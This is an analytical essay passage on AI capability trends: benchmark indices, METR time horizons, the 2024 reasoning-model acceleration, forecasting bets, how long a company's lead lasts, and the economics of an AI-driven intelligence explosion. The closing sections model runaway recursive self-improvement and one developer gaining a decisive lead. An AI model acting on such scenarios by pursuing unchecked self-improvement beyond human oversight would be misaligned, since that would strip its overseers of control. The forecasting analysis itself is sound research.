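The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability number, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's score on a benchmark then follows an S-curve. The score stays near guessing level when the model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, climbs steeply when the two are close, and levels off near 100%. Many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a statistical fit can estimate all these numbers together and compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

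METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR estimates the horizon by giving each model more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later revised this trend. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

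| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Latest trend | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some of the differences between rows come from changes in the tasks. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its older tasks and 131 days with the newer ones. Long tasks are also hard to time. In the January 2026 version, METR measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

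These problems affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might still affect the trend, but the reanalysis could not test this.

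A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Benchmark trends are therefore better evidence of how steadily AI has improved on well-defined tasks than of how much of a real job it can do.

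### The acceleration of 2024

A trend can break through a jump in level, called a discontinuity if it is large enough, or through a change in slope. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year. If a new method adds 8 points at once and the old rate then resumes, progress stays one year ahead of the old trend. If the method instead raises the rate to 16 points a year, progress is one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five. A change in slope gives people more warning than a jump but can eventually matter far more.

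Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising faster in April 2024. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores set between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on April 8, and the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast. METR's time horizons showed a similar acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024.

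Because there were only seventeen records, the researchers checked how much the result depended on particular models. They drew 2,000 random samples from their data and repeated the analysis on each. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. Progress probably sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the break probably came between March 2023 and August 2024. The researchers did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit equally well.

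People usually credit the acceleration to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. But OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, until September 2024, after the whole probable range for the break. This mismatch may come from the method used to estimate the break, which required the two lines to meet, so a jump in late 2024 would have pushed the estimated date earlier.

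A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and compared how well each predicted later results. For the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working machine learning code without outside tools, a task developers had trained them for less heavily. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

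The one-off advantage was modest by historical standards. On Epoch AI's index, the first o1 models raised the record from 132.3 points in May 2024 to 142.3 in December. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about 14 months instead of seven, so the models were about seven months ahead of trend. AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The faster progress came from more frequent records rather than larger individual steps. GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 raised the record by 8.7 and 7.2 points, although the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4 then held the record for nearly a year. No model after April 2024 raised it by more than 5.9 points, but ten models set new records in the next 20 months.

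### Was reasoning one large advance?

Comparing models with similar pretraining helps isolate the effect of reasoning. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures Kaplan published for Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
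| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining, but o1 and o3 scored higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. At the rate of improvement before April 2024, closing that gap would have taken more than two and a half years, but OpenAI released the two models about 11 months apart. OpenAI could also have improved other parts of training in that time, which may explain some of the gap.

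Anson Ho and his co-author Berg estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Tenfold is also the rarest multiplier Amodei described. If efficiency improved about sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would improve 36-fold in two years. A single tenfold gain would account for ln 10 / ln 36, or 64%, of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. The comparison is rough because reasoning helps much more with mathematics and programming than with many other tasks, but it suggests that one advance may have dominated progress in 2024 and 2025, much as the transformer dominated the years before.

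Whether this counts as one advance is debatable. Epoch AI points out that several changes came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, models produced long chains of reasoning, and companies spent more compute on running each model. The gain also came over several releases, with o1, o3 and GPT-5 each improving on the last. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought a sudden leap was plausible, and wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that large increases in reinforcement learning might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress was instead somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump.

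A single idea could speed up progress for only a few years. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. It can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips by raising the share to 50%. After that, the compute spent on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the company's total compute. For this reason, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, they were still growing at about the same rate.

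One possible reason is that pretraining has sped up as well. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, but it is based on only a few months of data. Reinforcement learning can't directly explain the change, because the loss is measured before that stage of training.

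### Releases that seemed to stand above the trend

Several models released in 2026 looked like jumps at first. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the model was so close to the limit of METR's tasks that the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, only a little above her original forecast.

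Claude Mythos followed Opus 4.6 by about two months and was much better at hacking. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos made about six months of progress in those two months on Anthropic's index. Outsiders converted the same scores to Epoch AI's scale, which allows comparison with other companies' models, and found that Mythos was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so Mythos could be an unusually large improvement for Anthropic but a normal one for the field.

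Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large. Even with the same amount of text, training it would have taken five times the compute, which is about 14 months of growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year. A company that increases compute this suddenly brings forward progress it would have made later, and cannot keep doing so. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This makes larger runs a weaker explanation for the year as a whole, although Mythos may have been an exception.

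A more consequential explanation is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2, since research also needs compute. Making six months of progress in two would require a factor of three. Evidence that AI speeds up research has since become stronger. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that extra AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, though he attributes part of the recent acceleration to the easy gains from reinforcement learning. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most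 informative.

One model is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Later models should return to the old trend if Mythos was ahead because of one large run, but keep rising above it if research has become faster. In simulations, Epoch AI's method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. The next candidate is an unreleased model from November 2026. 机器之心 reports that it has a much lower pretraining loss than earlier models and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

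### Why one test can leap while the average does not

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since well before reasoning models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. If abilities appear this way, researchers cannot predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

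Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the leaps came from how the tests were scored. Exact-match tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If successive models have error rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% per step, they will complete the whole task 1%, 12%, 36% and 60% of the time. The error rate halves with each model, but someone who sees only the final scores will think the ability appeared suddenly.

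This argument explains many leaps, but they still matter. A customer who needs a correct tax return gets little value from one that is right in 18 places out of 20. Forecasters, however, can track errors per step to anticipate the leap.

The Remote Labor Index, a current example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If scores follow an S-curve, the natural measure of progress is the logarithm of the odds of success, which rose from −3.66 to −0.35. Steady progress at that rate would have raised the score from 0.1% to 2.5% in the previous 13 months, which hardly anyone would have noticed, and would raise it from 41% to 95% in the next 13.

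The gap between models shrinks in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's table, so Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high. On the S-curve, that gap equals less than four months of progress at the average rate. This calculation assumes the curve fits, which a handful of scores can't confirm.

An index of 40 benchmarks smooths out leaps on individual benchmarks because they happen at different times, so it is useful for judging the overall rate of progress. But it can hide a sudden gain in the ability that matters most, such as hacking or AI research.

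### Predictions by Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into specific forecasts. In November 2021, they discussed EfficientZero, a recently released program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky thought that if the result was real, it disproved Christiano's view as applied to current AI.

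The 2,000-fold difference in frames was misleading because MuZero had reached a higher level of play. The writer Gwern estimated that MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match its performance. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, which suggested that the smaller team had not pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky conceded the point, telling Christiano "you win a Bayes point".

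During the exchange, Yudkowsky said that a tenfold improvement could start the kind of jumpy progress he meant. Ho and Berg's estimate for reasoning is about that size, and reasoning did speed up progress, but no foom has followed so far. Yudkowsky also said that the more likely danger was an innovation that made some crucial step possible for the first time, which might look like an improvement of only 20%. No measure of average efficiency would identify such an innovation in advance.

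Christiano accepted that large jumps happen in neglected fields. In an earlier discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he roughly calculated that DeepMind's best Go program was about 3,200 rating points above the leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and likely errors in the ratings, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

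Yudkowsky's forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, proved better than Christiano's. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They agreed that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI succeeded, since log₂(16/8) = 1, and that Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, since log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13.

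In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI said the model had the same time limits as human contestants and no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The forecasters had left it somewhat unclear whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year, but the result clearly fits Yudkowsky's forecast better.

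One bit is modest evidence, and Christiano noted that neither of them had studied the question carefully. The result is also better evidence about the speed of progress than about its lumpiness. A steady but steep trend could have reached a gold medal by 2025, and Christiano had expected progress to be slower as well as smoother. The two men had looked for predictions that would better distinguish their views, but found none that would resolve before AI had transformed the world.

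## Whether one team can keep a large advance to itself

A large advance gives a team a lasting lead only if its rivals can't copy it or find it themselves, and how long it stays private can matter as much as its size. DeepMind published results similar to EfficientZero's almost immediately, so the size of that gain hardly affected who was ahead.

Suppose one company makes eight gains of 1.2 times a year and another makes one tenfold gain every 20 months. Both rates amount to Amodei's fourfold improvement a year. Suppose also that each discovery stays secret for a fixed time and then reaches every rival, and that the rivals discover nothing of their own. If secrets last four months, the first company holds 8 × 4/12, or about 2.7, secret gains at any time, which give it a lead of 1.2^2.7, or 1.6 times. The second is ten times ahead for four months out of every 20 and level with its rivals for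 the other 16.

| How long a discovery stays secret | Typical lead from small gains | Share of the time with a tenfold lead from large gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 10% |
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 20% |
| 12 months | 4.3 times | 60% |

Both companies have nearly the same average lead on a logarithmic scale. Lumpiness determines whether a company has a small lead all the time or a big one occasionally, but its average lead depends on secrecy.

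### Finding the same thing independently

Scientists and inventors often make the same discovery independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary ingredients. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal case in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because others stopped working on the problem when they heard that someone had solved it.

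A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, since it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The second discovery can also come long after the first. Darwin had been developing his theory of natural selection for about twenty years when Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858.

How long a team keeps its lead depends largely on how many rivals are looking for the same idea. If each of *n* rivals has a constant chance of finding it and would need *T* years on average, the first of them finds it after *T*/*n* years on average. If each would need five years, the original discoverer's lead averages five years with one rival and six months with ten. The leading AI companies all work on much the same problems, so their discoveries should often coincide. One group could keep a neglected method of the kind Byrnes expects to itself for much longer.

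Two teams reached closely related results about fluids in September 2026, though not entirely independently. Mathematicians had long asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced AI-assisted results on several related problems, including the Euler equations, late on September 7. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes. A third group published a promising candidate for an Euler blowup at almost the same time, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that it still lacked a rigorous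 proof.

OpenAI started its search because of a rumour it heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had not quite solved one. OpenAI's agents found a proof about 88 hours after the company launched them. Both teams relied heavily on an unusual strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing.

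The two sides still dispute how much OpenAI benefited from its rivals' work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's models in his research and suggested that the company or its agents might have accessed that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

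The example is therefore better evidence about how information spreads than about independent discovery. Even an inaccurate rumour led a rival to put thousands of agents on the problem. OpenAI's proof assumed a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for Navier–Stokes without that force, as Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

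Reasoning models are a closer test, because the advance was a way of training AI. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, describing the method only in outline and hiding the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download the model. OpenAI had announced o3 by then, so it was still ahead, but other developers now had the main idea. The time it takes to catch up varies, since GPT-4's record had lasted nearly a year.

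### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected sharing to be much harder than this. The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the two men's published debate for predictions that later events had tested. For each one, it assessed whose followers would have been more surprised by the next 15 years.

| Yudkowsky's position | The review's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc was not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was clearly right |
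| AI would come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky looks right, but neither man was confident |
| AI systems would struggle to exchange what they had learned | Hanson was right to disagree |
| Improvements to one AI project would seldom help another | Hanson was right to disagree |
| Algorithms would matter much more than compute | Hanson was right to disagree |
| Human knowledge would matter little to an AI with the right design | Too unclear to call |
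| A handful of insights would take AI past human level | Leans towards Hanson, but depends on the interpretation |

The review concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, with the most confidence about sharing and compute. Hanson had reasoned from the history of other technologies. New products first appear in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a common design that makes it easier to share parts and improvements. AI developers did settle on a common design, the transformer, and a better transformer can help with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely reuse what one network has learned as the starting point for another. With some image generators, they can average the parameters of two versions and get a working combination of both.

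Several readers disagreed about learned content. One pointed out that two language models have no good way to exchange internal knowledge except by training one on the other's output. Another wrote that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw away what the old ones learned, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's.

These objections are largely right about the models' internals. Averaging parameters works for versions of the same model, and rival companies start from different models. But this protects a lead less than it seems to, because a rival doesn't need another model's internal knowledge if it can learn from that model's answers. Yudkowsky was partly right that it is hard for machines to share knowledge directly, but wrong to expect that this would keep improvements local.

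His mistake about compute also matters to the question of who can take a lead. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. If so, a small group with the right idea would have needed little else. According to the review, even companies that use relatively little compute now buy machines that would have been the most powerful supercomputers in the world in 2008. The need for so much hardware limits the number of companies that can compete.

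### Leads in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It published a new version of the index on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within three weeks, new models had changed the ranking (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026; *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

| Developer | Best score on October 27 | Best score by November 17 |
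|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 60 |

First place has often lasted only weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on September 1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). By October 27 another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day, though only selected users could try it, and Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it 12 days later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second when it was released on November 17, but its score would have been the highest nine days earlier.

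Which model leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from valuable fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, models from five companies each led at least one of the index's nine benchmarks. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored best on a test of working in a computer terminal.

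Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Estimates of how far these models trail the leader vary widely. Epoch AI has put the lag at about four months. On the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, was 12 points behind the leader. The best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, were 26 points behind.

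On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader. The tests changed more than the models did between versions, and benchmarks with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index's weight. On the new version, the gap was widest on difficult academic questions and scientific research. Developers may have prepared their open models for well-known public tests, or the older tests may have been too easy to show the difference. In either case, models with similar scores on public benchmarks can differ much more on unfamiliar work.

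All these scores depend partly on release dates, so two companies progressing equally fast can take turns in first place. The scores also cover only models that companies have chosen to show outsiders, so they are little evidence of what companies have in private. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on an unreleased model that the company called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model at the time.

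### The cost of catching up

The amount of compute a follower needs is another measure of how long a lead lasts. The estimate that this amount falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year comes from language models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of 13 levels on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, its author identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the falling minimum. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold per year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was close to 60-fold.

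For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 40 a year.

How long a capability stays exclusive depends heavily on the rate. The table shows how long a follower with less compute would need to match a model the leader has today. It includes a rate of threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining.

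| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Follower with a tenth of the leader's compute | Follower with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

These delays are for a follower whose own compute stays the same. They are also the time needed to match an old model, not to overtake the leader, which will have a better model by then. A follower could copy every capability within seven months and still remain seven months behind indefinitely.

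The estimate is very uncertain. The rates for individual levels range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. One critic argued that the result was driven by models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that the next model to reach the same level seems like a huge improvement. When the author reran the analysis without these models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable because the rates varied so much.

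Newer models may also look more efficient than they are if developers trained them for the tests or if test questions leaked into their training data. Reasoning models do more work on each answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used to run the model instead. After considering other evidence, the author's best guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. Even the critic thought that three times a year was too low for catching up, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size.

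Catching up can take fewer resources than moving ahead for reasons other than better science. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often use the leader's model to produce training data, while the leader had neither advantage. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the leading companies are improving their own methods.

### Secrecy, copying and compute

Advances that work better at scale favour the companies with the most compute, even when the advances are public. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has probably benefited large developers more than small ones. The scaling exponents they measured imply that a developer with 100 times as much compute as another gets about six times as large an efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to the transformer, whose design Google published for everyone.

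Compute also matters after training. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that can afford to run its best model at full effort on its own work therefore has an advantage over a rival with an equally good model and fewer chips.

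Companies now also reveal less. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof gives the number of agents, how they worked together and how many messages they sent, but not the training methods behind the model. Keeping a model private makes copying even harder, because rivals cannot collect its answers.

Once a company sells access to a model, its rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation, without access to its parameters. Distillation transfers much of what the company paid experts to write and check, but not the training settings and engineering methods that never appear in an answer. If those were the main source of progress, followers that mostly copy data should have trouble staying within a few months of the leaders. Some do stay that close, which suggests that data has been important, though they also have capable researchers.

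A company can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or by blocking suspicious customers. It has less control over public data. Any developer can download the open text collections that *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes and get part of the benefit without working out how to build them.

Researchers such as Kaplan, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also carry ideas between companies. California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Someone who changes jobs must leave the code behind, but still remembers which approaches worked and which did not. A large advance that is simple to describe is easier to carry this way than a hundred small adjustments, which are harder to remember and many of which would not suit another company's system.

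Large advances may therefore be easier to copy than an equal amount of progress made in small steps. If so, lumpy progress is less likely to produce lasting leads. A single striking result attracts attention, and its central idea may fit in a sentence, such as using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length. When a company has instead made many unremarkable improvements to its data and engineering, its rivals have no obvious idea to copy.

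### A few leading companies or one

Most of the forces that favour large developers give a small group of companies an advantage over everyone else, but not over one another. If three companies have similar amounts of compute, an innovation that works better at scale benefits all three. The high cost of training keeps out universities and small startups, but it does not stop Google from catching up with Anthropic. In November 2026, the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within five points of one another, while the best open-weight model on the October index was 14 points below Google's new score.

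One company could still get far ahead if it found something that the other large developers could not reproduce quickly. If efficiency normally improves about sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). A company that kept such a gain secret indefinitely could stay about 15 months ahead of otherwise equal rivals. If they reproduced it after four months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, the company would lose most of that lead at that point.

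A four-month lead could still be decisive if the company used it to do something its rivals could not undo. The rankings can't rule this out, since a company might gain such an advantage from a model it never releases. But events in autumn 2026 suggest that even a private lead can be brief. In early September, OpenAI had an unreleased model that could solve a Millennium Prize problem. By November 20, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model and, according to Tao, Alpöge had used another internal model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

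## What changes if AI systems do the research

AI companies have held only short leads while people did most of the research. Researchers at rival companies work at roughly the same speed and have months to copy or rediscover what others find. If AI systems take over the work, one company might get through years of research before its rivals can react. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers on its computers once AI systems match human experts and running costs are about the same as today's.

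Fast research could produce a large lead without any large discovery. One hundred improvements of 5% each raise efficiency about 130-fold. A company that finds 20 a year needs five years to get there, and its rivals pick up most of them along the way. If its AI systems find all 100 in three months and it keeps them private, its rivals face the equivalent of one 130-fold advance. In the earlier two-team example, such a gap was almost impossible only because being ahead did not help a team make discoveries faster.

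In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later popularised the name "recursive self-improvement". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that people use this term for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, as most technologies do, to one that fully automates that improvement. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing hardware stopped growing. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind, driven by better AI software alone. It could be much faster than one that depends on hardware, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips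 and data centres take years to build.

### The returns parameter

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI workforce. Economists describe this balance with a returns parameter, *r*. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, so if *r* is 1, efficiency also doubles.

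Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency lets those chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Doubling efficiency again requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

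2^(1/*r*) / 2.

The table applies this formula to a company whose first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Time until software is 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 6, 7.6, 9.5, 12 | 17.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3 | 2.2 years |

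Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, though software keeps improving in both cases. If *r* stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after about 29 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall as software approached its limits. The model doesn't show how far away those limits are.

The 1,024-fold gain could consist entirely of small steps, since it takes only 142 improvements of 5%. With an *r* of 1.5, the company would make the last 14 of them in about three weeks. A rival that stopped paying attention for a few months would find the leader far ahead, even though no single advance stood out.

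### Why the estimates straddle 1

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil et al., 2024) uses more careful statistical methods and warns that simple division probably greatly overestimates *r* for computer chess.

| Area of software | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 |
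| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data and the only central estimate below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence as inconclusive but strong enough to justify preparing for runaway growth. That seems fair, although the interval for Boolean satisfiability lies entirely above 1.

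Chan and colleagues cite later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The table's figures are similar. With an *r* of 1.5, the pace rises tenfold after ten doublings, which take 26 months if the first takes six months, or 17 months if it takes four.

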